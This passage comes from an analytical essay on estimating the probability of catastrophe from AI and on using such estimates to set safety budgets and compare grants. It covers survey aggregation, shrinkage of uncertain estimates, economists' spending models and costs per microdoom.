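Anyone who works from the average risk alone will miss this. In the middling world, doubled effort cuts the odds of catastrophe by about 26%. Applying that cut to the odds at the average risk of 30.8% lowers the risk to 24.7%, a gain of 6.1 points, more than twice the right answer. The shortcut assumes that effort works as well in every world as in the middling one, although the other worlds carry 60% of the weight.

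### Which input drives the result

A sensitivity table shows how much the answer changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In this table, changing one world's weight keeps the ratio between the other two weights the same.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Baseline risk | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of risk that doubled effort removes in the middling world | 6 | 1 to 12 | 30.8% throughout | 0.8 to 5.2 |
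| Weight of the middling world | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 31.1% to 30.5% | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| Points of risk that doubled effort removes in the hard world | 1 | 0 to 5 | 30.8% throughout | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| Weight of the hard world | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 23.4% to 45.6% | 3.0 to 2.4 |
| Risk in the hard world at expected effort | 90% | 70% to 99% | 26.8% to 32.6% | 2.8 throughout |

The baseline depends mostly on the probability assigned to the hard world, while the gain depends mostly on how much the effort helps in the middling world. Forecasters could therefore debate the baseline at length and learn almost nothing about the gain.

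The gain is also less certain than the baseline. Over these ranges, no single input changes the baseline by more than a factor of two, but one changes the gain by more than a factor of six. Estimating the gain requires everything that goes into the baseline, plus a guess about what extra effort achieves, and there is very little evidence for that guess. For example, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research.

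More than one input can also be wrong at once. For example, the points removed in the middling world could be 1, 6 or 12, and that world's weight could be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, with all nine combinations equally likely. The gain then ranges from 0.7 to 7.5 points, with an average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of about 2, while the baseline stays between 30.5% and 31.1%. A Monte Carlo simulation extends this by drawing every input at random thousands of times and recording the results.

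If a forecaster estimates the risk with and without extra effort separately, and each estimate has an independent error of 5 points, the difference has an error of about 7 points, far larger than the gain itself. Estimating the change within each world avoids much of this error. As the weight of the hard world goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk rises from 23% to 46% at expected effort and from 20% to 43% at doubled effort. Doubling the effort lowers the risk by 2.4 to 3.0 points at every weight in that range, so the near-complete overlap between the two risk ranges does not mean the effort could be useless.

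A useful report of the example would be: "Doubling the effort lowers the risk by about 2.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 7.5. The main uncertainty is how much it helps in the middling world, where we used a guess. If it lowers the risk there by less than 4 points, the total reduction is below 2." Readers who disagree with the guess can use the last sentence to see whether their disagreement matters. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends describing the knowledge behind an uncertain estimate and how strong that knowledge is.

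Once a forecaster knows which input matters most, that input is worth splitting into smaller questions. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), tracing step by step how a particular hazard could lead to harm can reduce some of the uncertainty about AI. In the example, that means asking which disasters the extra work would prevent in the middling world, and how.

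### How 18.7% became 1.6%

The best-known attempt to carry uncertainty through a whole estimate of AI risk is *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), an entry in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund. It uses a method from health economics and from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. That paper argued that the absence of visible aliens is less puzzling than it seems, because there can be a good chance that no alien civilisations exist even if the average estimate of their number is huge.

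Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk about the steps in Carlsmith's chain, reworded to assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Pooling the answers to each of the six questions and multiplying the results gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. Froolow then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one person's answer to each question at random and multiplying the six. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Averaging the log odds of all the worlds gave the headline figure of 1.6%.

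The distribution is lopsided because the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. A low probability at either step keeps the product low, because the other can't exceed 100%. So the risk is below 10% in three cases out of four. The average of the four is still 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities, 50% and 50%, so uncertainty lowers the risk in the typical case but leaves the average risk unchanged.

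The same holds for the survey. The ordinary average of the 5,000 simulated risks was 9.65%, and Froolow got nearly the same figure, 9.74%, by multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to each question. The 18.7% was higher because Froolow had pooled the answers to each question by log odds, which gives less weight to a few low answers when most are high. The simulation shows how widely the risk varies, but the drop from 18.7% to about 10% comes from changing how the answers are averaged, and the drop from there to 1.6% comes from changing how the simulated worlds are averaged.

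The ordinary average is the right one to use for a decision, as readers argued in replies to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. One described a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, where your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The average chance is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. Averaging the log odds gives a chance of about 9% and an expected loss of $11, so someone relying on it would turn down a good bet. Another reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure.

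Froolow conceded that there was an argument for either average but said that the spread mattered more than any single number. Suppose someone buys a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, then learns from a builder that one electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire, and the rest have 1%. A sensible owner would find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. This is a good reason to report the spread, though an owner with no time to find out could still bet on the average.

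The spread itself is somewhat doubtful, though, because random picking assumes that a person who gives a low answer to one question is no more likely to give a low answer to another. Low answers actually clustered more than chance would produce. Five of the 42 people gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. In the two-step example, if the probabilities are always both low or both high, the products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few people, and leaving out extreme answers raised it to about 7%.

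If the model instead required two things to go right for survival, each with either a 10% or a 90% chance, the risk would be above 90% in three of the four possible combinations.

Treating people's disagreements as a range of possible worlds has a deeper problem, which is that a survey can record the same answer from people who give it for different reasons. One person might say 50% because she thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might say 50% because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible.

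One of the replies shows why this matters for spending. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn might mean two equally likely urns with risks of 1% and 19%, or a 90% chance of an urn with a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of one with a 99.1% risk. Effort that can only improve the odds within an urn probably does more good with the first pair, but effort that can change which urn people draw from has far more to gain with the second.

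The three-world example assumes that effort can't change the weights. That makes sense if "hard" describes the mathematics of alignment. But a world may also be hard because anybody can build advanced AI, including groups with no safety staff, and governments could make that less likely. Moving 5 points of weight from the hard world to the middling one would lower the risk by 3 points, which is slightly more than the reduction from doubling the effort in the original example.

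### Three ways to pool experts

A forecaster who combines several people's estimates also has to choose which average to use. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The table compares the mean, the median, and the average of the log odds converted back into a probability.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 70% | 23.0% | 10% | 8.2% |
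| The lowest becomes 0.001% | 23.0% | 10% | 3.5% |
| The highest becomes 95% | 28.0% | 10% | 12.0% |

The mean depends mostly on the worried experts, and barely changes if the most sceptical one says one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Averaging the log odds is sensitive to both ends, so a single very confident sceptic can more than halve the resulting probability.

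It also fails if anybody answers 0%, because the log odds of 0% are negative infinity. Froolow replaced every 0% with 1%, so a person who wrote 0% counted as more worried than one who wrote 0.1%.

The best method depends on why the experts disagree. The mean fits cases where one expert has the right picture of the world and nobody can tell which. Averaging their log odds is better when they are equally good judges who interpret the same evidence slightly differently. With this method, if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. Some forecasters use it as their default for that reason, though Ord was among those who objected. A sensible compromise from the debate over Froolow's essay is to average the experts' log odds for each input, run the whole calculation with the remaining uncertainty, and take the ordinary mean of the results.

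Pooling can distort the estimated effect of resources even more than it distorts the baseline estimate. If three experts were each certain that we live in a different one of the three worlds above, doubling the effort would lower their risk estimates from 2% to 1.5%, 30% to 24%, and 90% to 89%.

| How the three experts are pooled | Risk at expected effort | Risk at doubled effort | Gain (points) |
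|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40.7% | 38.2% | 2.5 |
| Average log odds | 30.0% | 25.3% | 4.7 |
| Median | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0 |

The median of the three experts' individual gains is different again, at 1 point. So if a survey publishes only the median risk under each level of effort, readers could infer a gain six times as large as the median respondent expects. Researchers should ask each person for their risk estimates under both levels of effort and publish the individual differences.

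### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates as a guide. They say a forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record of personal judgment, and that none of these works for existential risk from AI.

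Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than AI risk because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. AI has no comparable record, and its risk depends on unknowns in technology and politics. Even the data that exist can mislead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

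In practice, a forecaster's record can't show whether to trust their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. Under one of these rules, there is also no limit to the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high.

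This is a strong argument against trusting anybody's choice between 1% and one in a million, but it is weaker against larger figures. A forecaster who says 30% whenever the true chance is 3% would expect fifteen events in fifty forecasts and see one or two, so the error would soon be noticeable. Even so, skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts. They are concerned about legitimacy when governments use them, because a government should be able to justify its restrictions to the people burdened by them. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think these would probably increase the risk.

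A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should help if the risk is high as well as if it is negligible. This seems right. Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even at negligible risk would rule out almost any expensive precaution, including ones worth having at a 5% risk. A government that declines to name a probability still has to decide, and its decision implies that the risk is above or below the level that would justify the cost.

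The argument about legitimacy still holds despite this reply, so an official probably shouldn't defend a costly law by quoting a survey median. It would be much more persuasive to show that the law is worthwhile under each of several defensible estimates, and to say at what estimate it would stop being worthwhile.

### Shrinking a speculative estimate

Karnofsky raises a different objection, which also applies to private donors, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He argues that the rougher an estimate is, the less a donor should trust it and the more they should adjust it towards a prior, meaning what they would have expected beforehand.

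One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It treats each beer as though it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review therefore scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred scores 4.88. The same principle works for estimates of what a donation achieves. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted figure is

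(prior / s² + estimate / e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is that of the error. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

Suppose a funder calculates a gain of 2.8 points from doubling the effort, with a standard error of 2 points. From experience with other ambitious programmes, the funder would have expected 1 point, give or take 1. The formula gives

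(1/1 + 2.8/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) ≈ 1.4

so half of the calculated gain disappears. If the prior were 1 point give or take 4, the answer would be 2.4. The adjustment therefore depends on how firmly the funder holds the prior, and Karnofsky admits that it is hard to justify one. Should a donor to a deworming charity start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity, or the average charity of any kind? The funder of AI safety has even less to go on.

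When large claims have no evidence behind them, the formula gives the larger ones a lower adjusted value. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X has an error as large as X itself. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky uses this against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

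That result depends on the bell curve, which makes huge values almost impossible. If the donor thinks in multiples instead, and is as unsure of the prior as of the estimate, a claim of 100 times the typical value shrinks to 10 times and a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to 100 times, so bigger claims still lead to bigger answers. A claim about AI safety also can't exceed the total risk, which is 30.8 points in the three-world example. Estimates become vast only when somebody multiplies a small change in risk by the value of all future lives.

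A funder can also shrink an estimate twice by mistake. If they chose 6 points for the middling world because ambitious programmes usually disappoint, they have already used the prior, and applying the formula to the result would count the same scepticism again.

Even unbiased estimates need to be shrunk when a funder uses them to choose between projects. Suppose ten grants would each avert 50 microdooms, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 127, so the chosen grant will usually achieve less than its estimate. This is the optimizer's curse, which Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The remedy is again to shrink each estimate towards a prior, with the least certain estimates shrunk the most. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises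 that remedy. One weakness is that a donor who can't estimate a charity's effect may be no better at choosing the prior.

Checking an estimate in several different ways helps more reliably, as GiveWell later emphasised. With the firm prior above, a second independent estimate of 2.8 points would raise the adjusted gain from 1.4 to 1.6 points, and four such estimates in total would raise it to 1.9. For AI, though, there are few truly independent estimates.

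### Giving a range of probabilities

Another option is to give two numbers instead of one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends separating the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe from the strength of the evidence against it. He uses the example of a six-sided die on which only three sides have been seen, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so what he calls the Belief in rolling a star is 17%. Two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of rolling one is 67%. Somebody who had to give a single probability might say a third, based on the visible sides.

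With AI, we lack evidence about most of the ways things could go. Lohn points out that one expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have evidence for it in a quarter of the ways things could go and evidence against it in the rest. Another might have evidence for it in only 0.1% and against it in 0.3%, with no idea about the other 99.6%. Both would report the same probability, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4, but they should respond very differently to a proposal for more research. Lohn suggests that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how certain the expert is that the catastrophe will happen, and how certain that it won't.

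When several experts disagree, the method's results depend on how their views are combined. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, combining their views gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If they are certain that the rest is safe, one standard rule (Dempster's) discards the contradictions between them and gives 4.2% for both measures. Another (Yager's) counts the contradictions as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. The rules also assume that the experts bring independent evidence, which is rarely true of AI. When the evidence isn't independent, he recommends a version of log-odds pooling.

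An interval is easier to use. A forecaster might say only that the hard world's weight lies between 0.1 and 0.4, instead of setting it at 0.2, and accept a baseline between 23% and 46%. This avoids false precision, but it covers only the possibilities that somebody has described. *Dark Speculation* (2025) stresses that with frontier AI, people may not be able to imagine all the events that matter. In the example, reserving a tenth of the weight for a fourth, undescribed world would put the baseline between 27.7% and 37.7%, depending on the risk in that world.

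Someone still has to decide how to use an interval. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the usual choice between the top of the range, which a cautious regulator can use to overestimate the risk on purpose, and the bottom, which a regulator can use to avoid unnecessary rules.

Using the top of the range to decide safety spending can backfire. In the example, the highest baseline comes from giving the hard world a weight of 0.4, and doubling the effort then gains 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 at the lowest baseline. An official who picks the most alarming estimate to be careful will therefore find slightly less reason to pay for safety work than one who picks the most reassuring. A cautious funder needs a range for the gain itself, and has to decide whether wasting the money or failing to spend it would be the greater mistake.

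## Using the estimate to set priorities

A funder who wants to lower the risk as much as possible should rank projects by how much risk each extra dollar removes. The size of a risk limits how much there is to remove, but it isn't part of this ratio. In the three-world example, the hard world accounted for more than half of the risk but almost none of the gain. Suppose $10 million averts 5 microdooms when spent on a risk of 30%, and 20 microdooms when spent on a risk of 1%. The money should go to the smaller risk first, until extra spending there does no more good than it would on the larger one.

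The same ratio can determine a total budget. Spending should continue until the reduction in risk from the next dollar is worth less than a dollar. Economists have tried to find that point for whole countries.

### A national budget for AI safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person (about $85,000). During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

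How much of that $100,000 to spend depends on what the spending achieves. Jones writes the risk of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

where N people each spend x, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. Returns diminish, because each further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on it. He calls this fraction ξ and considers values from 0 to 99%, which is close to admitting that nobody knows.

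The model's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
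| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

The best budget can shrink when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the risk instead of 50%, the best budget is smaller, because less money is needed to remove most of the risk.

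Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when, roughly,

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years before the danger arrives and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would fall to 0.6, and the country should spend nothing. The same happens if spending is a fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1%.

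These budgets look too high, though, apparently because of a units error. At the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. The formula in the March 2025 draft appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost.

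If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents under the baseline assumptions, so the best budget for a 1% risk is zero. Spending 1% of GDP becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.6%, and 15.8% of GDP becomes the best budget at a risk of 10%. Across the ranges Jones uses for his inputs, some spending is worthwhile in roughly 15% of cases, instead of two thirds. In the abstract of the published book chapter, Jones repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, but by the draft's arithmetic this would require a higher risk than he assumes. Many people who estimate the risk do put it higher, though their estimates often cover a longer period and include outcomes other than death.

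### Why another model gives a larger answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates what share of consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up, every year forever, to be certain that AI turns out well after a very powerful AI has taken over most decisions. If there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. This rises to about 25% if the economy grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the share is 87.5%.

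These figures are larger partly because they measure something different. The planner's payment removes the whole risk, so the formula has no equivalent of φ or ξ. It gives the most that anybody should pay to eliminate the risk with certainty, while Jones looks for the right amount to spend on mitigation that may not work.

The planner also has more to lose. Jones counts the remaining decades of an average American's life, while Growiec and Prettner count an endless future of very fast growth. By their formula, the 1% chance of immediate extinction alone justifies giving up about 19% of consumption if the economy grows by 30% a year, and about 11% if it grows at today's rate. Even the 11% reflects a high value of life, since their numbers imply that a year of life is worth nearly 11 times a year's consumption, compared with 4.5 times in Jones's baseline.

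The payments also assume that the takeover has happened. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even someone as unworried about AI as the researcher Yann LeCun should give up at least 10% of consumption. But to reproduce his estimate of less than 0.01%, they use a 50% chance that such AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. Someone with those beliefs who has to pay before knowing whether a takeover will happen should give up only about 0.14% of consumption to remove the two 1% risks.

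The same paper also covers when the planner should allow such an AI at all. The answer depends almost entirely on how fast extra wealth loses its value. Under one common assumption (logarithmic utility), the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. Under a slightly more cautious assumption, which Growiec and Prettner prefer, the limit is 0.28%. (Their text once mistakenly gives this as 0.0028%.) A government that wanted to use the model would first have to decide how fast extra wealth loses its value, and a small change in that assumption can change the acceptable risk 160-fold.

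### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use for road safety is enough to justify government spending on preventing catastrophes. Much of the writing on existential risk argues instead from the loss of all the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley think this is the wrong argument to put to a democratic government, because many voters don't share its premise and because it would justify heavy taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for the sake of tiny reductions in risk.

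They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
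2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. So the programme is worth its cost even if we give no weight to future generations or foreigners.

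Most of these assumptions are cautious. The weak one is that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the true figure is below about 0.06, the programme costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, and their best guess is five in a thousand. The claim sounds reasonable, but it rests on their judgment rather than on measurement.

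The programme is also mainly about pandemics. Only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI, so the total is a poor guide to whether the AI part is worth funding. If 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, one microdoom is worth $646 million, and the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it averts about 16 microdooms. The method counts only deaths, so it leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills nobody, an outcome that matters a lot here.

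### A bar in dollars per microdoom

A funder can use a price like $646 million per microdoom as its bar, the most it will pay for a given reduction in risk. Different funders will have different bars.

| Funder | What sets the bar | Dollars per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Value of American lives, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions | $646 million |
| Donor who wants to save people alive today | About $5,000 to save a life through a leading health charity | $40 million |
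| AI safety fund with a fixed budget | The least effective grant it can still afford | $1 million (invented) |

The second bar is $40 million per microdoom. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, one microdoom means 8,000 fewer deaths on average, and 8,000 × $5,000 is $40 million. The third bar depends on the fund's other options. The fund ranks its possible grants by cost per microdoom and pays for the cheapest first, so the bar is the cost per microdoom of the last grant it can afford. Anything more expensive would displace a better grant. A project at $5 million per microdoom might therefore be good value for a government but still the wrong choice for the fund.

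Few funders publish a figure like this. Longview Philanthropy advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but its method differs from GiveWell's, according to a reply written on its behalf to the forum question *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted in September 2025.

Donors who also value future generations will set a much higher bar, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that they usually set it too high. His argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) uses a simple model. Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value from its start onwards is v/r. A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

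f × r × v/r = f × v

The result does not depend on the risk r, because someone who thinks extinction is likely has more risk to remove but also expects humanity to die out soon after this century anyway. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

People who put an astronomical value on averting a microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of doom, usually assume that the danger will pass. Suppose 8 billion people live in each century. If the risk stays at 20% a century forever, humanity lasts about five more centuries on average if it survives this one. That is 40 billion lives, so averting a microdoom saves 40,000 lives in expectation. If the risk instead drops to 0.1% a century after humanity gets through the development of AI, the average becomes a thousand centuries, and averting a microdoom saves 8 million lives, 200 times as many. The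 assumption that the risk will drop may well be true, since an AI that people control could help with other dangers, but a donor who relies on it should say so.

Thorstad's objection matters when a donor compares AI safety with malaria nets, or decides how much to give in total. It doesn't affect the second and third bars, which don't count future lives. It also rarely changes how two AI safety projects rank, because it scales the value of both by the same factor. The exception is when one project reduces risk for longer than the other. Thorstad criticizes treating a cut in one period's risk as though it lasted forever, and a project that makes AI safer for five years may only postpone the same disaster.

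### Two projects that need different politics

Suppose the fund with the $1 million bar is considering two grants of $20 million. One would develop devices that let countries check each other's data centres, which matters mostly if governments are willing to sign a treaty. The other would develop cheap monitoring that a small team inside a company could install without slowing anyone down. This matters mostly when political will is low, as in the lower of Greenblatt's plans.

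| | Microdooms averted if political will is high | If it is low | Average if the chance of high will is 20% | Dollars per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification | 100 | 2 | 21.6 | $0.93 million |
| Cheap monitoring | 5 | 30 | 25.0 | $0.80 million |

With a 20% chance of high political will, both projects pass and monitoring is slightly better. Verification becomes the better project once that chance exceeds about 23%. If the chance is only 9%, verification fails because it averts about 11 microdooms on average, at $1.85 million each. The fund's estimate of political will can therefore affect its choice more than anything it learns about the two teams.

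The fund should average a project's microdooms across scenarios before dividing the cost by them. Verification costs $0.2 million per microdoom if political will is high and $10 million if it is low. The probability-weighted average of those two prices is about $8 million, and using it would lead the fund to reject a project that passes when the microdooms are averaged first. Considering only the most likely future leads to the same mistake.

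### When to split the money

If the fund has $40 million, it could pay for both projects or double its grant to one of them. Suppose the second $20 million given to the same project achieves half as much as the first.

| Chance of high political will | All on monitoring | All on verification | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 41.6 | 16.2 | 38.6 |
| 20% | 37.5 | 32.4 | 46.6 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 76.5 | 68.5 |

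The figures are microdooms averted. Splitting the money is best when the chance of high political will is between about 12% and 39%. Outside that range, giving one project its second $20 million averts more microdooms than giving the other its first.

The case for a portfolio here depends on diminishing returns, not on caution. An investor who splits savings between shares and bonds gives up some expected return to avoid ruin. A fund trying to help humanity survive has no similar reason to avert fewer microdooms in expectation, because a 1% chance of averting 1,000 microdooms lowers the overall risk by as much as a certainty of averting 10. If each extra dollar did as much good as the last, the fund should give all its money to the better project.

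A small gift, such as $50,000, often adds little to a project's total funding. Its first and last dollars then do about the same good, so the whole gift should go to the best use. The field as a whole still needs to fund a range of projects, but a single donor can help most by finding what other funders have left out.

The chance to learn more before choosing is another reason to keep more than one project going. If the fund could learn whether political will was high before spending its first $20 million, it would choose verification in one case and monitoring in the other. It would then avert an average of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 microdooms, compared with 25 if it had to choose now. Paying a little to keep both teams together until after an election could be well worth it, if the work could still be finished in time.

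Projects can also change each other's value. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection in wastewater would halve the second. Either project alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley expect the same pattern throughout catastrophe prevention, so they expect returns to fall steeply as spending rises. A project that passes the bar on its own can therefore fail it once others are funded.

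Some projects need each other. For example, verification devices are nearly useless without a treaty, and governments may refuse to sign a treaty without the devices. A fund that scores each project only on its own could reject both, so it should also score them as a pair.

### Comparing plans by what they need

Some people prefer to compare plans by counting the conditions each one needs. A plan may need the leading company to cooperate, a warning sign to appear in time, and AI systems to help with research without sabotaging it. If a plan needs eight such conditions, and each has a 90% chance of holding regardless of the others, the plan has about a 43% chance of working. With three independent plans like this, the chance that at least one works is about 81%. These people therefore advise favouring a broad set of plans that would fail for different reasons.

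Estimating the chance that at least one plan works can show what a portfolio is missing. Suppose all three plans need the leading company to cooperate, and there is an even chance that it will. The chance that at least one plan works then can't be above 50%, however good the plans are otherwise. A fund in that position should look for a project that doesn't need the company's help, even one that seems weak by itself.

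But counting conditions can't replace the estimate. A plan with one condition that has a 10% chance of holding is worse than a plan with eight conditions at 90% each. The count also leaves out how much difference money would make. If a plan depends on the result of an election that the fund can't affect, another $20 million for that plan may do nothing. The fund therefore still needs to estimate the grant's marginal effect, which is how much it raises the chance that some plan works.

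### Projects whose numbers are easy to inflate

Suppose the fund receives a third proposal, a $20 million campaign to increase political will. Assume that the risk is 60% if political will is low and 30% if it is high, and that political will causes the whole difference. Each percentage point the campaign adds to the chance of high political will then averts 3,000 microdooms. To meet a bar of $1 million per microdoom, the campaign has to avert 20, so it needs to raise that chance by only about 0.007 percentage points, or one in 15,000.

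Almost any campaign sounds able to do that, and nobody could tell afterwards whether it had. If a supporter writes down a modest-looking 0.1 points, the campaign gets credit for 300 microdooms at $67,000 each, which makes it 12 times as cost-effective as the monitoring project. Nobody can observe the monitoring project's microdooms either, but people can check the steps towards them, such as whether the tool catches sabotage in tests and whether companies install it. Each check limits how large a number the project's supporters can claim. A fund that just picks the lowest cost per microdoom will therefore tend to choose projects that nobody can check.

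The campaign could also do harm, for example by making AI safety a party issue. Suppose it will either raise or lower the chance of high political will by half a percentage point. If the chance that it helps is 51%, it averts 30 microdooms on average and easily passes the bar, but if the chance is 49%, it adds 30. The estimate is therefore less precise than it looks, because its sign depends on a difference that no forecaster can reliably detect.

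That isn't a reason to reject campaigns. Political will may matter more than anything else a donor can affect, and a rule that funds only measurable work would have its own bias. A better response is to make the claims easier to compare:

- The fund, and not the applicants, chooses the baseline risk, the chance of high political will and the gap between the two worlds, and uses the same figures for every proposal.
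- Each applicant says what the project must achieve to pass the bar, and what people would see within a year if it were on course.
- Somebody who doesn't want the project to go ahead estimates the chance that it does harm.

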